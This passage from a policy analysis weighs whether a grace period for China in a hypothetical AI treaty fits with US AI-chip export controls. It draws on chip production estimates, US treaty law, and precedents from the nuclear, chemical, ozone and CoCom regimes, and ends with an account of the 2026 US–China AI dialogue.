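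So China would have both the permission and the means to reach the hypothetical treaty's threshold. It would also be allowed to reach 10<sup>28</sup> operations, but for some years it would have hardly any way to do so.

### How many more chips can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. These are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches about the same share, even though it assumes two million Huawei chips.

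The shortage is mainly of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which makes them less useful for much AI work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic estimate for the processors themselves, which is that China could make tens of millions a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Without enough fast memory, though, most of those processors would not become good AI chips.

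Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic case for Chinese memory. That would still be far less than Nvidia's output, but 12 million is enough for 240 clusters of 50,000 H100-equivalents. If the treaty began in 2027, China might be short of chips at first and well supplied for the last six or seven years, so the grace period would become more valuable to China and more worrying to the United States as it went on.

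### Could China blame US licence refusals?

China would probably ask for technology as well as time, since developing countries got both under the ozone treaty. Suppose the AI treaty copied paragraphs 5 to 7 of that treaty's Article 5 and replaced ozone-friendly technology with AI hardware. When China's duties began in year 10, it could notify the secretariat that it had taken all practicable steps but could not comply because the promised technology had not arrived.

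China could easily find evidence that the United States was not keeping a treaty promise to take every practicable step to share the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its presumption of denial, so China would not need to point to individual refusals. Even the rule that opened sales of the H200 would help China's case. In it, BIS explains that the conditions should ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The United States would find that aim hard to reconcile with its promise.

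The United States could reasonably reply that China would not need Nvidia's best chips to comply. An AI developer can admit inspectors or delay a training run with the hardware it already has, whereas a refrigerator factory cannot stop using CFCs until it has a substitute. China might need help with monitoring devices or safety tests, and a narrow clause could cover those.

American negotiators could also point out that Beijing has caused part of the shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes the government promoting Chinese hardware while H200 shipments stalled. In November, Beijing was still holding up H200s in Hong Kong. Chinese suppliers have gained from this policy, delivering 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less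 than 60%*.

China might benefit from the procedure even if it lost the argument, because its notification would pause any non-compliance case until the parties next met, perhaps for a year. A year's extra use of CFCs does limited harm, but in a year a cluster of 50,000 H100s could finish six training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. China would already have those models by the time the United States could block an extension of the pause.

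### Allowances based on past use

The hypothetical treaty limits individual training runs, so it needs no baseline. A treaty that capped each country's total computing power would need one. The Kigali Amendment bases allowances on past use, and that method would be very unfavourable to China. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI. If countries received allowances in the same proportions, the United States could have seven times as much computing power as China. Beijing would object that the treaty made the effects of the export controls permanent.

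Equal allowances per head would favor China too much. The American share is now about 30 times China's per head, but China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so equal limits per head would let China have four times as much computing power as the United States. The Senate seems very unlikely to accept that.

China could ask for later baseline years, as it got for HFCs. When use is growing quickly, the choice of years matters enormously. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a country's use starts at 100 units and grows at that rate. It averages 325 units over the first three years:

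(100 + 250 + 625) ÷ 3 = 325

Moving the three-year window back by two years raises the average more than sixfold, to about 2,030. China's baseline years for HFCs were nine years later than those of most developed countries.

Under the controls, China's chip use would probably grow more slowly at first and then speed up. Huawei's output with Chinese memory might rise from about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 to as many as 18 million in 2030. Beijing would therefore want the baseline years to be as late as possible. It would also have a reason to collect chips in those years even if it didn't need them. Just admitting the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside the country.

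The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person, but no one has proposed a similar cap for chips. The United States could distort the baseline too, by refusing more licences during the baseline years and so permanently reducing China's allowance.

Smuggled chips make the count even harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. A treaty that counted these chips would reward smuggling. If it left them out, China would have a reason to hide them from the inspectors.

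### Would US law let a president promise chips?

A president could allow chip sales to China without new legislation, because the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS wide discretion over licences. One of the act's stated aims is to restrict exports to fulfil the country's "declared international obligations", but nothing in it requires BIS to approve a sale because of a treaty. The act also exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary court review, so Nvidia or a Chinese buyer would struggle to challenge a refusal.

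The harder problem is making a promise last ten years, a period that would include at least two presidential elections. US law offers three main ways to make an international agreement:

- A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.
- A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses.
- A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers. It is the quickest of the three, but it cannot override a statute, and the next president can usually abandon it.

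Even if the Senate approved the treaty, China might not get the chips. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally but is enforceable in American courts only if the treaty itself has that effect or Congress passes a law to implement it. A later act of Congress also overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. If the Senate approved the deal and Congress then passed something like the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China, the sales could stop. BIS would be following American law, even though the United States would be breaking its commitment under international law.

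Under the ozone treaty, the parties agreed how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, the United States could use where it had no good substitute. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that the agency had allowed more than this decision permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that decisions the parties make after ratification are not law that American courts can enforce. By the same reasoning, if the parties to an AI treaty decided that the United States owed China more chips, BIS could probably ignore that decision without breaking US law.

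China has not obtained relief from the controls through the World Trade Organization (WTO). In December 2022 it brought case DS615 against the chip controls the United States had introduced that October, arguing that they broke trade rules against export restrictions and discrimination. The United States replied that WTO dispute settlement could not decide national security matters. No panel has ruled on the case.

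The American answer relies on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in a few listed situations, including trade that supplies a military establishment and an emergency in international relations. The United States reads this to mean that each member judges for itself, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel reviewed Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine and accepted it, and in December 2022 another rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington's appeal of the 2022 ruling remains undecided because the United States blocks new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

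American negotiators would almost certainly want a similar exception in an AI treaty. It would let the United States sign a treaty promising technology and still refuse to sell chips. But China could use the exception too, for instance by declaring in year 10 that foreign inspectors in a data centre threatened its essential security interests and turning them away.

### The countries in between

A grace period for China would also affect Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where most buyers already need licences. The treaty would have to specify whether China's start date or the host country's applied to a Chinese company working in one of them.

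Environmental treaties normally apply by territory, so a German-owned factory in Shanghai counts towards China's limits. BIS considers where a company is headquartered as well as where it operates. Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a large model in Malaysia in year 3. If the treaty applies by territory and Malaysia, like China, has until year 10, the company can go ahead without inspection. If Malaysia's duties began in year 0, the company needs approval there but not in Shanghai. If the treaty applies by headquarters instead, Malaysia might have to let Chinese companies do what it forbids its own. In each case, BIS could still refuse to let the company use American chips.

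ChinaTalk estimates that China rents just over a million H100-equivalents, mostly in South-East Asia, which is 36 per cent of its total computing power. If BIS refused every application to continue renting, the total would fall from about 2.8 million to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are much use for large training runs, because sending data between China and the sites causes delays. That reasoning seems doubtful, since the heavy data traffic in training is between chips at the same site.

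Under the November 2026 rule, a host government such as Malaysia might have to help stop a training run that the treaty allowed, or face the import restrictions that BIS has threatened.

The grace period would also give Chinese companies more reason to want advanced chips, and some might smuggle them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Malaysia has begun to respond, with its trade minister saying in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If smuggling continued, the commerce secretary could extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim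 Final Rule* (2026). Countries that had no part in negotiating the treaty could lose access to chips as a result.

### Do the controls make the grace period safe?

Supporters could argue that the grace period and the export controls are compatible, because the United States can accept a late start to China's duties if the controls limit what China can do in the meantime. In return for waiting, the United States would get a Chinese promise to accept inspections, and it would keep the controls as leverage in case China broke that promise in year 10. Without the controls, Chinese developers could catch up with or overtake American developers who were waiting for approval.

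The Institute for Progress contends that American chip sales would add to China's total computing power and do little to slow its chip industry, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. It also estimates that with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, Chinese developers could match American training supercomputers for 50 per cent more money. If so, relaxing the controls to make the grace period more useful would also increase the danger.

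The argument is strongest for very large training runs. At a threshold of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, Horinger could barely finish one run in the entire grace period. At 10<sup>26</sup>, it could finish about ten a year, so the controls would offset little of the risk. The US government could set the higher threshold, but then American companies could also train much larger models without inspection.

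A threshold that made the grace period safe for the United States would also make it less attractive to China. These are Beijing's choices:

| | China stays out | China joins with a grace period |
|---|---|---|
| China's duties before year 10 | None | None |
| China's duties from year 10 | None | Inspection and approval |
| Access to American chips | Restricted | Restricted |
| American duties | None, if the treaty depends on China joining | Inspection and approval from year 0 |

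Only the last row gives China a reason to join, though it could be a strong one. American companies have far more computing power, and Chinese officials may think that inspecting them for ten years is worth accepting inspections later. They may also fear an accident in an American laboratory. But China would gain little if inspectors approved American training runs quickly, and nothing if the United States would have bound itself anyway. The ozone treaty offered much more, because joining brought money and protection from a trade ban. Under the hypothetical treaty, China would face the chip controls whether it joined or not.

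Another objection is that a delay could allow harm that governments may be unable to detect in time or contain afterward. Damage to the ozone layer builds up with each tonne of chemicals, so there was time to detect and stop the illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China. A single AI system could do great damage before anyone noticed, and no government can recall its weights once other people have copied them.

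How much the controls would help depends on how risky each training run is. If every uninspected run has the same independent chance *p* of producing a disastrous system, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers would carry out 100 such runs during the grace period without the controls and 10 with them. If each run has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the controls reduce the overall risk from 9.5 per cent to 1 per cent. But if each run has a 10 per cent chance, the overall risk is still 65 per cent with the controls. Unlike limits on chips, inspections could reduce the danger of each run.

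The controls would also become less effective as training methods improved. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10<sup>28</sup> operations in year 0 would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in year 10, and a company could train it in about a year on 758 rented H100s. The actual rate is uncertain, but any steady improvement would make the controls weakest late in the grace period, when China would probably also be making the most chips of its own.

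## What happened when earlier treaties promised access that suppliers withheld?

The suppliers mostly kept their controls, and the treaties survived anyway. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties promised civilian trade to countries that gave up those weapons, but the main exporters kept deciding for themselves what to sell. Under the ozone treaty, Indian companies could not license an important refrigerant at a price they would pay, and one eventually made it without a licence. The Cold War embargo on China involved no treaty promise. The United States and its allies restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, then dropped the extra restrictions as their interests changed.

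### The "inalienable right" to nuclear energy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept international inspections, partly in return for Article IV. That article gives every party an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The parties also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article sets no quantities or deadlines, and it does not say who decides whether a refusal to sell breaks the promise.

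In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, they agreed to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, because both kinds of plant can produce material for bombs. The restraint applied to sales to treaty members too.

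South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and had arranged to buy a plutonium plant from France, but it cancelled the purchase in early 1976 under American pressure. Washington had good reason to be suspicious, because the South Korean government had been secretly working towards a bomb.

The US Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites if they wanted to buy American reactors or fuel. Existing customers had about two years to comply. The act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that buyers would need American consent before extracting plutonium from American fuel. The European Community resisted, and presidents kept nuclear trade with it going through yearly waivers until the mid-1990s.

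India had more trouble getting the fuel it was promised. The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years, but the deal came into dispute because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspection. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved more fuel against the advice of his nuclear regulators, and the Senate came within two votes of stopping him. The two governments settled the dispute in 1982 by letting France supply the fuel instead, which kept the reactors running.

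Suppliers defend their refusals by pointing out that Article IV protects peaceful use only "in conformity with" the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, which sets out the American position, argues that a country's right to benefits depends on whether it meets its non-proliferation duties, and that suppliers have a duty not to help anyone build a bomb. This is a good reason to refuse a country under suspicion, but a less convincing reason to refuse an enrichment plant to a country with a clean inspection record.

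Developing countries complained for years about the withheld access. The treaty's 1980 review conference failed to agree on a final document, partly because of this dispute, and a committee of the International Atomic Energy Agency spent most of the decade trying and failing to find common rules on supply. But in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and endorsed the suppliers' main condition, inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites. Few members wanted an enrichment plant badly enough to give up a treaty that kept their neighbours from building bombs.

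### How India got out of the restricted class

In July 2005 George W. Bush promised India full cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. India had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, intended to keep them and still refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States wanted India as a partner, in part to balance China. India's power reactors were running at only about half capacity because the country was short of uranium.

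Congress exempted India from the 1978 act's requirement for inspections at all nuclear sites. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 members and decided by consensus, also waived the requirement. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, reaffirmed its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and promised not to spread enrichment technology. The other eight reactors and all its weapons facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

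India got access on easier terms than treaty members such as Brazil and Indonesia, which had opened every site to inspection to qualify for the same trade. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused. The treaty did not entitle India to the waiver, and US export rules likewise do not entitle any country to leave Country Group D:5.

India's waiver shows that suppliers can reclassify a country quickly once the most powerful of them wants to. India had faced restrictions for more than three decades, but the waiver came three years after Bush's promise. China would have difficulty repeating this with AI chips, since one of India's advantages was that the United States wanted to balance China.

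China has also been on the suppliers' side of this dispute. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and in 2016 it opposed India's application for membership because India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By that reasoning, access should depend on joining the treaty, not on good relations with the United States. If China joined an AI agreement, it could use the same argument to ask for chips.

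### A promise to review chemical export controls

The Australia Group began in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The group's members agree on lists of chemicals and equipment for which their exporters need a licence, but they have no legally binding obligations, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*.

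By 1992 governments were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for everyone and sends inspectors to chemical plants. Article XI repeats the nuclear treaty's promise of "the fullest possible exchange", but for chemicals and related equipment and knowledge. It goes further than the nuclear treaty by barring parties from keeping restrictions on trade with each other that are incompatible with the convention. Parties must also review their national chemical trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's purpose.

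Several developing countries asked why a country that had accepted all this should still face the Australia Group's controls. In August 1992 the group's members promised the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that they would review their controls as the convention took effect, aiming to remove them for parties that fully complied with it.

Britain was already lowering expectations that November. A member of Parliament asked whether countries that signed the convention should remain subject to the group's controls. Douglas Hogg, answering for the government, confirmed that the group would review its work for consistency with the convention, but said Britain would seek to "maintain effective controls", according to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament.

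In 1994, three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force, the Australia Group reaffirmed the 1992 statement but declared that its members' licensing was already consistent with Article XI, because it was "focussed solely on preventing assistance to activities banned under the CWC". The group had decided the question in its own favour, and on its reading members had no controls to remove.

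Iran and other critics continued to call for the Australia Group's abolition, but its members instead adopted formal guidelines for transfers in 2002. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they also emphasised that they all belonged to the convention and that licensing allowed legitimate trade to grow. Australia still defended the controls in November 2024, when its representative called them a "cornerstone" of international rules in *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*. Forty-two countries and the European Union took part in the group's June 2026 meeting in Paris (Australia Group, 2026).

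The members never carried out the general removal of export controls that they had set as their aim in 1992. The wording allowed this because it stated an aim rather than a commitment and let each government judge whether a buyer was in full compliance. Critics instead received training and laboratory help from the convention's organisation in The Hague. In 2011 the parties also agreed on a framework for carrying out Article XI, but it did not oblige any exporter to drop a control. India, once among the group's critics, joined it in 2018.

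The convention has done well despite this. It has 193 parties, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

The controls harm honest buyers less than the dispute might suggest. The group lists sodium fluoride, for example, because it can help make sarin, but water companies also use it to protect teeth. Member countries require a licence to export it and normally refuse one only if they suspect a weapons use. The 1994 argument fits that kind of control fairly well, but it would not fit a presumption of denial for AI chips, under which BIS can refuse a Chinese buyer without suspecting that buyer of anything.

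### The price of HFC-134a

HFC-134a replaced CFCs in most new refrigerators and car air conditioners in the 1990s. Only a few companies knew how to make it on a large scale, including DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's commercial interests helped shape the ozone treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few others a new and better market. These companies had little reason to help Indian or Chinese competitors enter it.

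Governments had promised in Article 10A to help transfer substitutes on fair terms, but private companies held the patents and the know-how. The best-known figures come from a case study by Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade official. A supplier quoted an Indian producer $25 million for the technology. It also offered a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or a deal that restricted exports from India. The Indian side thought a fair price was between $2 million and $8 million and refused all three offers. Both the quote and the estimate come from the would-be buyers, who had an interest in showing that the price was unreasonable. Korean and Chinese producers reported similar difficulties.

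Sources conflict on whether the Multilateral Fund would pay for patent licences. *The gas game*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that patent holders asked "prohibitive" rates and that the fund would not cover royalties or patents. Yet the parties' 1992 list of eligible costs includes both, and Seidel and Ye (2015) write in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* that estimates of the fund's needs should "continue to include" licensing fees. Probably the fund could pay for licences in principle but would not pay the price quoted for this one. In 1999 it agreed to pay India $82 million to end all its CFC production, and the quoted licence fee would have been 30 per cent of that.

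The fund let countries decide how to spend the money it gave them for closing CFC factories, and China put part of its share into a new HFC-134a plant, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy centre. C2ES also notes that some patents were more than ten years old when governments signed the treaty in 1987 and were expiring by the time developing countries had to act. If so, the grace period helped producers by letting them wait for the patents to run out, which its drafters may not have planned.

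While they waited, many developing countries turned to HCFCs, which were cheaper and easier to obtain. Some factories then had to convert a second time when limits on HCFCs began.

By the end of 2014, one company in India, SRF, was making HFC-134a, according to Bailey in *DuPont's pharma-grade propellant business acquired by SRF*. That December, SRF agreed to buy DuPont's worldwide business in medical-grade HFC-134a, which is used in inhalers, along with the technology for its own plant, according to SRF (2015). Chinese companies exported so much HFC-134a that the United States imposed anti-dumping duties on their product in 2017.

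The argument has since moved to the next generation of refrigerants, known as HFOs. Down To Earth's *A monopoly like none other* counts 107 Indian patent applications by Honeywell, DuPont, Arkema and other multinationals. The companies filed the most from 2008 to 2010, when governments were starting to discuss limits on HFCs.

The treaty survived partly because suppliers withheld much less than the United States does with AI chips. They restricted the technology for making HFC-134a but sold the chemical itself. An Indian refrigerator company could meet its treaty obligations with imports, even if an Indian chemical company lost the business. The United States restricts both advanced chips and the machines for making them.

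### CoCom and the "China differential"

In January 1950, the United States and its allies began meeting in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to keep from communist countries. CoCom had no founding treaty and could not enforce its decisions, as the US Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Nobody had promised China access, so China's treatment depended entirely on what the suppliers wanted.

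During the Korean War, CoCom's members embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the "China differential". British critics observed that the Soviet Union could buy the extra goods and send them on to China. Britain, Japan, France and West Germany were the main countries pressing for change from 1954, according to a US government paper in the CIA's archive.

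The United States was also losing leverage over Western Europe. In 1949 its aid to the region was more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was larger than the aid.

On 30 May 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Britain stayed in CoCom, and goods on the Soviet list remained under control for China too. Lloyd expected most of the other members to follow, and they did. American officials had quarrelled with their allies for several years over the extra controls on China, although they estimated that ending them would raise Western exports only "very slight[ly]" (CIA, *Summary Report and Recommendations*).

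The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971. According to Nimmo's *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1984), American companies could not sell China about 1,100 items that communist countries could freely buy elsewhere.

The 1979 chapter treats China and the Soviet Union as equal under CoCom after 1957, but Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, found in Japanese, American and European archives that CoCom introduced another differential against China in 1969. It covered 42 items and was meant to slow China's nuclear weapons programme. By March 1975, CoCom's members had removed every item except the computer.

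### Computers for China

American officials told CoCom in 1968 that China should get no controlled computers, because China could use them to improve warheads and missiles. Japan and Britain wanted to sell them for civilian work. By the mid-1970s Chinese officials wanted computers to search for oil, and France, Britain and Japan were competing to sell them.

In May 1975 the French branch of Control Data, an American company, applied to sell China a Cyber 172 to process data on offshore oil. China refused inspections of the kind that the Soviet Union accepted. After months of bargaining, the compromise was that the company would keep a technician at the site for 18 months, but without free access to the computer. Washington approved the sale in October 1976. Paperwork then delayed the machine until September 1979, more than four years after the application. Gong also describes a Burroughs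 computer whose sale Washington refused outright in 1975. It was about as powerful as the Cyber, but China could have put it to many more uses.

American policy changed more decisively when relations with Moscow collapsed. The United States established full diplomatic relations with China in 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, CoCom's members agreed to treat China better than the Soviet Union. West German officials had warned that favouring one communist country might destroy CoCom, but it lasted until 1994.

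China's place in the American country groups of the time, which Nimmo traces, shows how far it moved:

| From | Country group | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| The early Cold War | Z, the most restricted | Cuba, North Korea and North Vietnam |
| Shortly after 1971 | Y | The Soviet Union and most of its allies |
| April 1980 | P | None |
| November 1983 | V | NATO allies, Japan, India and most of Africa |

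China's new group did not give it the same access France had. The US government sorted advanced goods for China into three zones. It expected to approve about three-quarters of applications routinely in a "green" zone, which included many medium-sized computers. Several agencies reviewed more advanced goods, with a presumption of approval. Goods on a secret "red" list still faced a strong presumption of denial. Officials expected high-technology sales to China to reach $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 1984, up from $350 million in 1982.

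When CoCom closed in March 1994, the Clinton administration lifted restrictions on most commercial computers for China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales*. China was still under the 1989 arms embargo, which later put it in the most restricted group for AI chips.

Gong attributes the end of the restrictions to competition among the allies and their growing agreement that China was not a threat. The second cause probably mattered more to Washington, which made its largest concessions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China had accepted only modest checks on its use of the computers. The United States and China have no common enemy today, so China would probably have to offer more in return for AI chips.

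### Which of these lessons apply to AI chips?

Three differences between the cases affect how well a supplier can hold out, and how much the buyer loses in the meantime.

| Goods | Who could supply them | How quickly they aged | What restricted buyers could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel and reactors for India | Seven countries at first, dozens by 2008 | Slowly; a reactor lasts for decades | Reactors and bombs, but too little uranium |
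| Chemicals | Dozens of countries | Hardly at all | Many of the chemicals |
| HFC-134a technology | A few companies | Slowly | CFCs at first, then HFC-134a |
| Computers for China in the 1970s | The United States, Japan and several European countries | Quickly | Computers about ten years behind American ones |
| AI chips for China in 2026 | Mainly Nvidia and AMD, with TSMC making most of the chips | Quickly | Good chips, but far too few |

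Britain could break ranks in 1957 because British companies made goods that China wanted. A British government that disagreed with BIS today would have no equivalent of Nvidia's chips to sell. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but American export rules apply there too. Computers were the last item in the second differential, which fits this explanation because the United States had a large lead in computing. In this respect, the AI controls look much sturdier than CoCom's.

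US chip controls are more exposed to pressure from inside the United States. American companies made about half of all requests to CoCom for exceptions in the 1970s, even though their government was the strictest member. In 1977 CoCom approved 836 requests and rejected 31, 30 of which the United States had objected to. Nvidia now has the most to gain from sales to China, and its arguments helped open the way for H200 sales there. A government that controls exports may therefore relax its rules even if no ally defies it.

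Chips become outdated quickly, so a vague promise of access is much less valuable for them than it was for chemicals. An Indian company that learned to make HFC-134a fifteen years late could still sell it. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of the H100, which came out roughly two years earlier. If chips kept improving at that rate, a chip that arrived four years and four months late, as long as China waited for its Cyber 172, would have about a sixth of the newest model's computing power. American officials could honour a promise of access and still keep China well behind by delaying sales that long.

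Older chips still have value, as the tripling of the H200's unofficial price in China shows. But data centres replace their chips every few years, so China would need new deliveries throughout a ten-year grace period, and Washington would have many chances to stop them.

China's own technology gives it some protection against being denied supplies, but less than India or the refrigerant makers eventually had. A company that can make HFC-134a can expand by building a bigger plant, but Huawei cannot expand that way while it is short of fast memory. India in 2008 is the closer comparison, since it knew how to build reactors but was short of fuel for them. The shortage gave India a reason to accept inspections, and suppliers had reason to settle because decades of refusing to supply India had not made it give up its nuclear weapons.

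In the 1980s, some of the computers China imported sat unused because factories lacked trained staff or reliable electricity, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987). Today, Chinese companies could use hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips almost immediately, so they would lose more from a broken promise of access than their predecessors did, and the United States would take a greater risk by keeping that promise.

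## Can a grace period and the controls be made to fit?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a grace period for China in an AI agreement or offered to trade chips for limits on AI. Their talks have covered smaller matters, chiefly how to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious accident. Negotiators could fit a grace period and the export controls together in several ways, but the terms that Washington would accept most readily give China the least reason to join.

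### What the two governments have agreed so far

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the two countries' regular trade talks. Bessent said beforehand that he wanted to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the dialogue but did not describe what the two sides said about AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

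Xi Jinping then visited Washington. By the end of the summit on 26 September, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

Even an incident channel takes some preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

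On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This comes closer than anything else the governments have mentioned to the duties an AI treaty might contain, but exchanging methods does not oblige either side to use them.

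Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US government announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

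Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi's statement was broader. The state news agency Xinhua quoted him as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

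It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced that it happened. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays a December report in the South China Morning Post that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

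The mood between the US and China has worsened since Shenzhen. On 30 November three US departments and agencies warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, partly because China may punish them for complying with US export controls. China's Commerce Ministry told the US to "stop its malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

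### What each side says about chips and slowing down

In September Trump said he did not want to share American AI with China. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, putting the lead at a year or a year and a half. He also refused to slow American development. By late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His position on chips changed less. He wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not have minded selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

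Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage AI's risks together with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Bessent made a similar point on CNBC, saying that keeping humans in charge of military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that in the race itself "we must stay ahead".

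Trump's cabinet disagrees about how many chips to sell China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS and oversees the licences, favours selling American chips to China. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, is more hawkish. He complained in November that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict certain Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A deal that exchanged chips for inspections would need support from both.

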